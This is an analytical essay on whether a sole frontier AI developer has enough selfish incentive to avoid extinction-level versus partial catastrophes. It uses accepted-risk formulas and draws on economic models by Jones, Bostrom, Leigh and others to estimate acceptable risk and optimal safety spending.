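# Extinction-level and partial AI catastrophes: how much of each risk a sole developer bears

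## The argument that developers guard against extinction because they would die too

A few developers build frontier AI systems, the most capable ones at any given time, and some of the people building them think these systems could cause a catastrophe. An extinction-level catastrophe would kill everyone, including the people who decided to run the risk. A partial catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or the collapse of a country's financial system, would do very great harm but leave most of humanity alive, and it could leave the developer unharmed.

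An argument about incentives starts from this difference. A developer has a selfish reason to avoid human extinction, because its own leaders and staff would die too. It may have no such reason to avoid a partial catastrophe, because the victims can all be other people. If both claims hold, a self-interested developer will take some care to prevent extinction but too little to prevent catastrophes just short of it, even without pressure from competitors.

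### The terms, with a boiler as the example

Suppose a block of flats has twenty residents, including the landlord, and its boiler needs a $10,000 repair. Without the repair, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the boiler will explode and kill everyone in the building. Skipping the repair saves the landlord $10,000, which is her gain (V). She counts her own death as a $10 million loss (D). Her expected loss is $1,000, less than she saves, so she skips the repair. If each resident's death is counted as the same loss, the expected loss for all twenty is $20,000, twice the price of the repair.

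Economists call the harm to the other nineteen residents an externality, meaning harm from a decision that falls on people other than the one deciding. The landlord internalizes harm when she counts it in her own decision, either because she bears it or because someone, such as a court, makes her pay for it. The tenants are outsiders, since they bear the harm and have no part in the choice. The landlord's accepted risk is the highest probability of disaster at which she would still go ahead. Here it is 1 in 1,000, where her own expected loss equals the saving. Someone deciding on behalf of all twenty residents would accept at most 1 in 20,000.

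If the boiler instead leaks carbon monoxide into the flats on the far side of the building, where the landlord does not live, she loses nothing herself. Unless she cares about her tenants or expects a lawsuit, she would accept any level of risk. The explosion corresponds to extinction and the leak to a partial catastrophe.

A sole developer is one firm, state or consortium that develops frontier AI with no rival close enough to overtake it. It alone is in charge of the frontier system, and it has no need to hurry.

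### Who makes the argument

Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley, gave a plain version of the first half in August 2019. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he guessed very roughly that there was a 90% chance of AI not causing extinction by working against humans, even without extra effort from people who worry about the long-term future. His main reason was that AI would develop gradually enough for people to correct it, but he also expected the institutions building it to be careful, since extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. An interviewer wondered whether competition might push developers on despite safety failures. Shah thought the usual comparison with nuclear war was misleading, because a nuclear threat works by hurting the other side, whereas with AI, "if the destruction happens, that affects you too". Even if the United States and China each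 believed that the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do the full range of human intellectual work) would win everything, he expected them to take far fewer risks than that prize alone would suggest, because extinction is worse than losing. By December 2025, when Wiblin recorded a podcast interview with him, Shah worked for an AI developer himself, as head of AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind.

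Matthew Barnett used the point more combatively in June 2024, in a comment on *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Barnes 2024). That post presented a report for donors by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving. One passage of the report likened AI companies to chemical firms that pollute rivers and to banks whose failure endangers the whole financial system, because the companies earn the profits while society at large bears the harm. Barnett disagreed. He wrote that existential risk falls on developers and the rest of society alike, so it is unclear that developers have any incentive to race dangerously, provided they are fully rational and know the relevant facts. He thought the problem was instead that nobody can easily predict what the wide deployment of AI will do over decades, so developers may act unwisely out of ignorance. If the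 problem is an externality, and the benefits to others do not outweigh it, the remedy could look like a tax on AI development or regulation with a similar effect. If it is ignorance, research into how AI will change the world looks more useful.

Barnett has a point about the river comparison. A chemical company's directors can avoid drinking the water they pollute, but AI developers would die in an extinction along with everyone else. However, his reply doesn't apply to harms short of extinction, where the comparison may fit quite well.

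Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that artificial superintelligence would kill everyone. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the book's online companion, they address a question from readers about why anyone would build something that would kill its builders too. A cynical answer is that an engineer who believes a rival laboratory will destroy the world anyway may as well collect a large salary first. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is partly true but overstated. They give more weight to the many inventors who have hurt themselves by mistake, such as the Austrian rocket pioneer Max Valier, who was killed by one of his own experimental engines in 1930. They also think that people in the field have got used to odds that other engineers would find absurd. Bridge builders aim for a chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000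 over fifty years, while Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of civilization at 10 to 25 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that many who quote such figures do not believe them the way people believe in traffic when they are about to cross a road.

Barnett thinks AI is much less dangerous than Yudkowsky and Soares do, but they all trace the danger largely to poor judgement. Barnett's conclusion holds only for developers who are rational and well informed, and Yudkowsky and Soares deny that actual developers are. Fear of death restrains people only to the extent that they believe they may die and mind dying. Some people in the field may not mind. If Anyone Builds It quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wondering aloud whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed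 us all. Someone who held that view would lose less from extinction than the argument assumes.

### Where extinction ends and partial catastrophe begins

Published definitions put the line in various places, mostly for reasons that have nothing to do with who bears the loss. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh, has the cleanest one. Extinction is the complete loss of the species, with no survivors and no recovery. Leigh writes social welfare as

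W = E ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) S_t dt

where c_t is consumption at time t, u the wellbeing it yields, ρ the rate at which society discounts the future, and E an average over what might happen. S_t equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. An ordinary disaster lowers c_t for a time. Extinction switches S_t to 0 for good, and everything that would have followed drops out of the sum. Leigh adds that a catastrophe which permanently forecloses recovery could belong in the same category. The formula has only one survival term, for the species as a whole, so the developer's own survival appears nowhere in it. Two disasters that lower consumption equally reduce W equally, even if one of them kills the developer and the other does not touch it.

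American federal law makes a similar distinction. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, quoted in *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024), defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, and a global catastrophic risk as one involving events serious enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population across a wide area and still allows eventual recovery. People can be affected without being killed, so mass unemployment or the crippling of a nation's financial system can qualify.

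California's threshold is far lower. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and share their assessments of catastrophic risk. Ten percent of humanity is about 800 million people, so the two thresholds differ by a factor of about 16 million, though one counts people affected and the other counts deaths and serious injuries. The Californian definition also has no upper limit, so it covers both an accident that kills or seriously injures 51 people and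 human extinction.

None of these thresholds depends on whether the people who took the risk are among the victims. They are by definition if humanity goes extinct, but for any smaller catastrophe one has to find out.

The hardest cases lie between extinction and partial catastrophe. The review *Extinction of the human species* follows a common usage in which existential risk also covers the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential, including a collapse from which survivors never recover. The philosopher Hilary Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that people who study these risks worry at least as much about outcomes that would be similarly bad without killing everyone. Grey and Segerie list two such outcomes for AI. Advanced systems could permanently disempower humanity, or help set up a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove.

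These cases may carry much of the probability. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) puts typical median forecasts of total extinction at around 5%, and assumes 15% for a wider class of catastrophic outcomes that includes permanent loss of human control. If the wider figure contains the narrower one, two thirds of it consists of outcomes with survivors, though the paper acknowledges that its numbers are uncertain. In a poll of 2,778 AI researchers that Leigh cites, the median answers were 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, but the questions combined extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so the answers don't show how likely a developer is to die from its own product.

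If humanity survives but loses control, what a developer loses depends on who or what ends up in charge. If the AI system does, the developer loses the gain it hoped for, and its members live on in the same reduced position as everyone else. They might consider this almost as bad as death, or much better. In a permanent dictatorship, however, the developer could be the dictator. Leigh warns that a government or corporation with machine intelligence far beyond the human level might gain an advantage so overwhelming that political correction no longer works. This is an existential catastrophe on the broad definition, but it would be a success for the people at the top. Barnett's sentence about shared risk is therefore true of extinction but too strong for existential risk as most of the literature defines it.

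### Two meanings of "self-internalizing"

Extinction risk could be called "self-internalizing", because the developer takes the harm into account without being forced to. But the term has two possible meanings, and people who make the argument tend to shift from one to the other. The weaker claim is that the developer's own loss, D, far exceeds its own gain, V. The stronger claim is that the developer bears the whole social cost, so its selfish calculation gives the same answer as that of an imagined social planner who counts everyone's gains and losses.

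The landlord example shows how much these claims differ. Her death would be a loss to her a thousand times as large as what she saves by skipping the repair, so the weaker claim easily holds. But her share borne, her own loss as a fraction of the total harm, is one twentieth, and she still skips the repair in cases where the residents together would have the boiler fixed.

In an extinction, ten board members who count only their own lives bear about one part in 800 million of the deaths. A state bears a larger share if its leaders value every citizen's life as they value their own, but even the most populous states hold less than a fifth of the people alive. Counting future generations would make these shares smaller still. Leigh notes in the Australian Treasury lecture that people not yet born cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue for damages. Some philosophers deny that anyone is harmed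 by never coming into existence, but the shares given here already leave out the unborn.

Extinction can therefore meet the weaker claim but never the stronger one. Katja Grace described the consequence in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022): most of the harm from extinction falls on others, so a person who risks it for private gain will take more risk than is best for society, even if they sincerely want humanity to survive. Tan (2025) reaches a similar result in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, using a formal model of two rivals racing to AGI. Each player would lose D in a global ruin and counts that loss in full. Both still deploy too early by the social planner's standard, because together they would lose 2D. Tan describes such players as internalizing the cost of global ruin, which is true only in the weaker sense.

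Barnett's comment touches on a serious complication, which is that the benefits of AI also spill over to other people. A developer that bore a millionth of the harm and received a millionth of the benefit would weigh the two just as a social planner does. A small share of the harm therefore proves nothing until it is compared with the developer's share of the gains. In extinction everyone loses roughly the same thing, one life, but the gains are unlikely to be equal, since profits and power go first to whoever builds and owns the system. Leigh judges that firms and states capture much of the upside and bear only a fraction of the downside. The argument about extinction needs only the weaker premise that a developer's members expect to gain more from success than the average person does. If they do, the developer's choice leans towards too much risk.

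An altruistic developer might count everyone's losses as its own. That would be a reason to trust altruists, but it doesn't depend on the fact that the developer would die too.

### Why this matters for replacing a race with one project

One argument for a single national or international AI project is that rivalry makes developers reckless. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials in a race might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. In the model of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a frontrunner that fears catastrophe and is confident of winning may choose to pause, but two states will both press on if each fears being overtaken more than it fears catastrophe. Grace similarly observes that people who would refuse to deploy a dangerous system if the choice were theirs alone have a reason to deploy it once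 they believe others will anyway.

Without a rival, these motives lose most of their force, and the developer is left with its own V and D. This gives some protection against extinction, because a sole developer that expects to die in a failure has both the time and a reason to wait. In a partial catastrophe, D may be close to zero, in which case ending the race removes the pressure to hurry but gives the developer no reason to care about the victims.

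The choice between the two meanings also affects how much outside control such a project would need. If the developer bore all the harm from extinction, regulators could rely on its instinct for self-preservation to limit that risk and focus on the partial harms. If it merely has a lot to lose, it may accept a level of danger that suits its own members but is still far too high for the billions of people outside the project.

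## How much risk of death a self-interested developer would accept

Treat the developer as one person who gains V if the AI works as intended and loses D if it kills everyone, and call the chance of extinction p. If everyone dies, the developer doesn't get V either. On selfish grounds, going ahead is worthwhile if

(1 − p)V ≥ pD

and the accepted risk, the value of p at which the two sides are equal, is

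p* = V / (V + D).

With V = 10 and D = 90, the developer goes ahead at any risk up to 10%. The landlord's figure of 1 in 1,000 was V/D, because she would already have her $10,000 if the boiler exploded. The new formula gives 1 in 1,001, which is almost the same because her loss is a thousand times her gain.

A social planner applies the same rule to the sum of everyone's gains and losses. Suppose each of the eight billion people alive would gain 10 from success and lose 90 from extinction. The totals are 80 billion and 720 billion, so the planner would also accept a 10% risk.

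The two figures match only if the planner leaves out future people. After an extinction they would never live, while most of them would gain little from having AI now rather than some decades later, after more safety work. Counting them adds much more to the loss than to the gain, so the planner's figure drops below 10%.

If the developer's gain is ten times larger and nothing else changes, its accepted risk rises to 100/190, or 53%, although it would still die in the catastrophe. The planner's figure stays at 10%, since one person's extra gain is negligible in a total of 80 billion. At a risk of 50%, the developer expects a net gain of 5, while each of the other people expects a net loss of 40.

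### What money is worth to someone who may die

V and D measure wellbeing, so ten times as much money doesn't make V ten times as large. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) examined how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for growth. The answer depended largely on how quickly the benefit of extra money declines as people get richer. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024).

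In the simpler of his two models, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, five times the long-run American rate. Each year of running the AI also carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to run it, and another year is worth the risk as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g

where δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, expressed in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of American life at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000 per person, so v starts at roughly 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and an extra dollar does less for them. If δ is 1%, they should stop when v reaches 10.

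Under logarithmic utility, where every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, v rises very slowly. It reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years, and the cumulative chance of extinction over that time is about 1 in 3. A higher value of the parameter γ means stronger aversion to risk, and the logarithmic case is γ = 1. At γ = 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, however much consumption grows. Society then stops after four and a half years, 57% richer, having run a 4% risk. At γ = 3, the risk it runs is 2%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should not start in any of these cases. Jones says he made up both yearly risks for illustration.

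Population size cancels out of his equations because everyone enjoys the same growth and runs the same risk. A selfish person with an average share of the gains would therefore make the same choice as the planner in the model.

A developer may expect much more than an average share. The figures below apply Jones's utility curves to a single developer, which he did not do himself. If the wellbeing of the dead is zero, as he assumes, an average American life today scores 6 on the logarithmic curve, and a life with ten times the consumption scores 8.3. D is then 6 and V is 2.3, so the developer would accept a 28% risk. Accepting the 53% risk in the earlier example would require a thousandfold increase in consumption. On the γ = 2 curve, an average American life today also scores 6, but the ceiling is 7, so even unlimited wealth justifies a risk of only 1 in 7. Someone who already consumes ten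 times the American average scores 6.9 on this curve and would accept a risk of at most 1.4%.

Jones concludes that poor people generally have more reason than rich people to gamble with their lives for higher living standards. By that reasoning, the wealthy founders of AI companies should be among the most cautious people. If they aren't, they may be less averse to risk than the γ = 2 curve implies, think the danger is small, or want something they cannot already buy, such as power, fame or a much longer life.

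### Longer lives

In his second model, Jones lets AI lengthen life as well as raise consumption. Society risks extinction once, when it adopts the technology. If U₀ is total wellbeing without AI and U₁ is total wellbeing if AI succeeds, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − U₀/U₁. This is V/(V + D) again, where V is the gain from success, U₁ − U₀, and D is the loss from death, U₀.

The table gives his results. "Longer lives" means that AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. "Unlimited wealth" means that consumption immediately becomes infinite.

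| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

At γ = 2, unlimited wealth justifies a 7.1% risk of death, half of the 1 in 7 calculated above, because ordinary growth would eventually provide half of that gain without AI. Doubling the length of life justifies a far higher risk than any amount of wealth does, because the benefit of extra years isn't limited by the ceiling on what consumption can provide, and because years of life are also what extinction takes away.

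Giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk if AI leaves lifespans unchanged, but raises it if AI lengthens them. With unlimited wealth and γ = 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same, but rises from 30% to 91% if AI doubles them, because all later generations live longer too. The rise depends on the choice being between AI now and no AI ever. If a safer AI could bring the same long lives later, future people would lose little from the delay. Jones acknowledges that he leaves out delay and safety research. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to cover decisions to pause. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, he reported that pausing was optimal in some cases.

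### Bostrom's 97%

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a developer's fear of death, usually a reason for caution, can also be a reason to hurry. Everyone now alive will otherwise die, and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might prevent that. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing AI to bypass surgery for advanced heart disease rather than to Russian roulette. Without the operation, the patient's risk of dying on any one day is small, but it adds up to near certainty. The patient could die during the operation or gain many more years of good health. Disease, ageing and other tragedies kill about 170,000 people a day, so on this view leaving things as they are is not a safe option.

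His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of healthy people in their early twenties, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

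(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when x is below about 97%. In the terms used above, D is 40 years and V is the additional 1,360.

Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative because superintelligence could also prevent accidents and infections. But the threshold depends heavily on how much longer people would live, and would be 33% if life expectancy rose only from 40 years to 60. He applies the 97% threshold only to extinction. An AI with the wrong goals might leave some people alive, so he thinks the tolerable chance of building such an AI could be higher still.

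The calculation also gives a year of life a thousand years from now the same value as next year. Bostrom introduces a discount rate later in the paper, with 3% a year as his medium value. Using that rate in the go/no-go comparison lowers the threshold from 97% to 44%. He also allows for people valuing extra years less as their lives get longer. He points out that few people would stake their lives on a coin flip that doubled their remaining years if they won, though the bet is fair in expected years. Both changes usually make later launches more attractive, but he finds that very long waits are best only in rather special conditions.

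### If the developer can wait

The 97% belongs to a choice between now and never. In Bostrom's timing models, safety work lowers the risk each year, while people go on dying of other causes. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ the rate after a successful one, and r the yearly rate at which the risk declines. Then the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

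Above that level, another year of safety work saves more expected life than another year of ordinary deaths costs. With his death rates of 1 in 40 and 1 in 1,400, and no discounting, the formula gives these figures:

| Fall in risk per year | Risk at which launching beats waiting | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
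| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |

A short wait is enough if safety improves quickly, but if it barely improves, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. The longest waits are warranted when safety improves at a moderate rate, and Bostrom finds that most of these are still shorter than ten years.

These figures are far below 97%, but several are very high by ordinary standards. A person who cared only about their own life expectancy would launch at a 19% risk of killing everyone, even though continued work would cut that risk by a tenth every year.

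The option of waiting also limits how much a concentrated gain raises the accepted risk. Suppose success would make each year of the developer's life a thousand times better. In a choice between now and never, this pushes the accepted risk close to 100%. If the developer can wait and the risk falls by 10% a year, the accepted risk rises only from 18.6% to 19.2%. With a bigger gain at stake, the developer also loses more if the launch fails, so it waits for better odds, and its main reason not to wait longer is that it might die first. Bostrom describes the same levelling off for the population as a whole, but it is much weaker for an impatient developer. With a discount rate of 3%, the thousandfold gain raises the accepted risk from 15% to 34%.

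The 53% in the opening example therefore applies to a developer that must act now or lose its chance, perhaps because a rival is close behind. A sole developer can usually wait, so the size of its prize matters less, as long as it is patient and its position is secure.

Bostrom cites a simpler timing model from 2021, by Binder, that shows why selfish actors accept more risk than humanity should. The aim in Binder's model is to reach a good outcome before some other disaster strikes. It is best to launch when the risk from AI has fallen to m/(m + r), where m is the yearly chance of the other disaster and r is the rate at which safety improves. For humanity as a whole, m is the chance that something other than AI wipes out the species. If this is 0.1% a year and the risk from AI falls by 10% a year, humanity should wait until the AI risk is just under 1%. For a selfish person, m is their own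 chance of dying. If that is 2.5% a year, they launch when the AI risk is 19%. Both would lose everything in an extinction, but the selfish person accepts more risk because they can't survive for a very long time without AI, as the species could.

Bostrom also separates the years before a full system exists from any pause between its completion and its launch. He expects safety work to go fastest just after completion, when researchers can study the actual system and use its abilities to help them. They would solve the easiest problems within weeks or months, and progress would then slow. In many versions of this model, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years, and it can be worth speeding up development to reach that pause sooner. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When he adds safety tests that a system can pass or fail, the best plan is to launch early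 after good results and hold back after bad ones, rather than fix a launch date in advance. The tests therefore help only if the developer is willing to act on them.

### Objections to the calculation

Bostrom limits his analysis to people already alive. He leaves the interests of future generations to later work, and sets aside more exotic considerations such as aliens and the moral status of digital minds. He also excludes the possibility that participants in a successful launch might get an outsized share of the profits and glory. The omission of future generations matters most for a judgement about society, but the omission of profits and glory may matter more for predicting what a developer will do.

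In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds it hard to excuse Bostrom for considering only living people, since Bostrom's earlier work did so much to bring future generations into the subject. He calls the passage announcing this restriction a "deniability clause", because Bostrom can answer any complaint by saying that he merely worked out what one moral view implies. Häggström also doubts that the calculation describes what living people want. He expects that an average person, asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would reject 95%, 20% and even 1%. Under the rule V/(V + D), someone who refuses a 1% risk must count the loss as more than 99 times the gain. Life-years alone would not produce such a ratio, so people who answer this way presumably care about other things, such as the survival of the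 world they know.

Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström would require agreement from at least a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched superintelligence. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025), he concedes that the medical idea of informed consent fits badly here, because giving every individual a veto would amount to a ban. He instead wants democratic consent from voters who know about the risk. The surgery comparison is weak here because a heart patient decides whether to risk their own life, whereas a developer who finds the odds attractive would be risking everyone's.

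A further objection concerns a footnote in which Bostrom lets the risk figure stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A 97% chance of extinction then has the same value as the certain death of 97% of humanity, with the survivors living for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second monstrous, and anyone who cares about the future at all should think the first is worse, since it would probably end humanity. Bostrom has answered that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting a technology go ahead, even when the numbers are the same.

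Jones acknowledges a similar limitation. His model treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each individual faces the same odds. Many people feel that extinction is worse, and he notes that accounting for this view would lower the acceptable risk. A selfish developer has no reason to account for it if a partial catastrophe is as likely to kill the developer as anyone else. A developer certain to survive the partial catastrophe would face no added risk of death from it.

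Bostrom has also replied that he meant 97% only as the risk up to which a launch raises life expectancy in his simplest model, not as an acceptable risk. He writes in the paper that the analysis does not by itself support any policy. His distinction is fair, though he invited the confusion by heading the table of these thresholds "Acceptable AI-risk". The distinction doesn't matter for a developer that cares only about its own lifespan, because it would accept any launch that raises its life expectancy.

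Some people state an acceptable risk directly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this number a person's Faust parameter and sets his own at 2%, because he thinks AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström discusses Aaronson's figure in a 2025 paper and warns against applying such a figure separately to every new model. At 2% per release, humanity's chance of survival drops below one half after 35 releases. A developer's own rule can go wrong in the same way if V is the whole prize each time instead of what the next release adds. The developer will then accept far more total risk than its own interests justify.

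### Late deaths, older leaders and children

The analysis so far assumes that the catastrophe happens at launch. AI Impacts points out that it could be decades away, in which case the people who took the risk enjoy the benefits first. A developer that receives V whatever happens later goes ahead if V is at least pD, so its accepted risk is V/D. It may also die of something else before the catastrophe. With a death rate of 2.5% a year, its chance of surviving thirty years is 47%. In the opening example, the expected value of D then falls from 90 to about 43, and the accepted risk rises from 10% to 24%.

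Even someone who cares a great deal about humanity might accept a moderate chance of extinction. AI Impacts imagines a person who must either deploy the largest model yet or cancel the project, and who thinks there is a 1% chance that the model ends humanity. Cancelling would badly damage their career. They value humanity's future highly, but less than ten times as highly as their career. If they valued it exactly ten times as highly, and cancelling would end their career, they would still deploy the model at any risk up to 1 in 11. A 1% risk would deter them only if they valued humanity's future at least 99 times as highly as their career.

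The acceptable risk also depends on age. Bostrom notes that old and sick people have more reason to want an early launch, since they may not live to see a later one. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, his timing formula implies that someone with 60 years left should wait until the risk falls to 13%, while someone with 10 years left should launch at 48%. These figures are rough because the formula assumes a constant death rate, while real death rates rise with age. Still, two leaders of the same project who agree about the danger could want different launch dates just because one is older.

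Concern for children and grandchildren can lower the risk an older leader would accept. If the person with 10 years left counts a grandchild with 60 years left as equal to themselves, the risk at which they should launch falls from 48% to about 35%. Bostrom thinks the effects of concern for family roughly cancel out across a whole population, because young people also want their parents and grandparents to live. This may be right for the world as a whole, but the effects need not cancel out among the few people who lead a developer.

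The accepted risk also depends on whether the family shares the developer's special gain. Suppose the developer with V = 100 and D = 90 has two children and values each child's life as much as its own. If each child would get only the ordinary gain of 10, the combined gain is 120 and the combined loss is 270, so the accepted risk falls from 53% to 31%. If each child would also gain 100, the accepted risk stays at 53%.

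## Why fear for one's own life pays for too little safety work

Launching an AI system and paying to make it safer are different decisions for a selfish developer. A launch exposes everyone to the danger and may benefit everyone. But the developer alone pays for another year of testing, which protects everyone alive by lowering the risk of extinction.

If N people would each gain V from a successful launch and lose D from extinction, N cancels out of the launch decision, and a planner accepts the same risk as one selfish person. Now let x be the money spent on safety and p(x) the chance of extinction that remains. With V and D in dollars, the selfish developer's expected payoff is

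V − p(x)(V + D) − x

and it keeps spending only while the next dollar lowers the risk by at least 1/(V + D). The planner keeps spending until the next dollar lowers the risk by just 1/(N(V + D)), because that dollar protects N people. N no longer cancels out.

### What a lower risk is worth, and to whom

Economists price small reductions in risk with the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, the value of a statistical life is the $10 million they would together pay to prevent one expected death. It is not the price of any particular person's life, and few people would agree to die for that sum. According to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, researchers estimate the value by asking people what they would pay, or by looking at what people spend on smoke alarms and how much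 extra employers pay for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million.

Suppose a programme of safety work costs $10 billion and lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $10,000 to each person.

| Whose lives count | Number of people | Value of the lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| One executive | 1 | $10,000 |
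| A firm's owners and staff | 10,000 | $100 million |
| The population of the United States | 330 million | $3.3 trillion |
| Everyone alive | 8 billion | $80 trillion |

The firm's people would pay 1% of the programme's cost to protect their own lives, so the firm would turn it down. For the United States, the benefit is 330 times the cost. The world total overstates what people would actually pay because it applies an American figure to much poorer countries. If willingness to pay rises in line with income, the total is about $13 trillion, of which the American share is about a quarter.

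Very rich people are a partial exception. A founder worth $100 billion might well pay $100 million, a thousandth of that fortune, to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. That would add as much as the other 10,000 people would pay combined.

Lowering the risk also protects the firm's prize. If the firm expects $1 trillion from a successful launch, lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points adds $1 billion to its expected gain, ten times what its people would pay for their own safety. So although a bigger prize makes a developer more willing to launch at a given risk, it also makes the developer more willing to pay to reduce that risk. In this example, the prize would have to be nearly $10 trillion before the firm would fund the programme.

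The person who decides how much to spend on safety may not bear the cost. An executive who owns 1% of the firm bears $100 million of it for a benefit of $10,000, but a salaried manager with no shares bears almost none. Fear of death could therefore lead such a manager to spend more on safety than the owners want, at least until the owners notice.

### Why the beneficiaries don't pay the developer

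Economists call something a public good if nobody can be kept from enjoying it and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for others. Leigh, in the Australian Treasury lecture, describes the survival of the species as a global public good. If one country pays to reduce the risk of extinction, every other country benefits, so each has a reason to let others pay. He adds that spending on capabilities brings private gains, while the gains from safety spending go largely to society.

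A sole developer can't leave safety work to a rival, because nobody else controls the frontier system, but the other people who benefit from that work can still leave the developer to pay for it. In principle, they could pay the developer to do more. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist who usually favours free markets, explains why such bargains are hard to strike. A noisy bakery can negotiate with a few neighbours, but one that pollutes a whole city's air affects too many people to negotiate with. AI affects the whole world, and people disagree about whether there is any danger.

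A reader of the essay asked why a chief executive who values survival would keep investing in capabilities. If the risk were above the level he accepts for himself, he would have a selfish reason to stop. Below that level, he may want to go ahead and still find most further safety work too expensive, even if that work would be worth far more to the world than it costs.

### How much a whole society should spend

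In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will develop AI and calculates how much society should pay to make it safer. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the average American produces in a year.

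In his model, a typical person has income y and divides it between consumption c and safety spending x, so as to maximize

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) β L

where u(c) is wellbeing now, δ(x) is a one-time risk of extinction, L is the wellbeing the person expects from the rest of their life, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. It pays to spend more until the wellbeing lost with the next dollar equals the extra chance of survival multiplied by βL.

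Jones's baseline has a 1% extinction risk after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would reduce the risk to 0.75%. Under these assumptions, optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years. The other rows of the table change one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Recommended share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
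| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk, not half | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is twenty years away | 10.2% |
| A future generation as large as the present one also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran ten million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges, including extinction risks between 0% and 2%. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

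These recommendations look too high even on Jones's own assumptions. He uses a yearly GDP of $85,000 per person, so spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. That spending lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model appears to include the safety gained from ten years of spending but only one year's cost. With all ten years' costs included, the best level of spending in the baseline is zero, because even the first dollar buys less than 50 cents' worth of safety. The same is true of all the other rows except the last.

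The case for heavy spending then depends on a larger risk or cheaper safety work. If the risk is 5% and everything else stays at the baseline, the corrected calculation supports spending about 8% of GDP a year. In slides from August 2025, Jones described $100 billion, a third of 1% of American GDP, as straightforward to justify. That sum is worth spending if it lowers the risk by 0.003 percentage points, but his baseline assumes it would lower it by only about a third as much.

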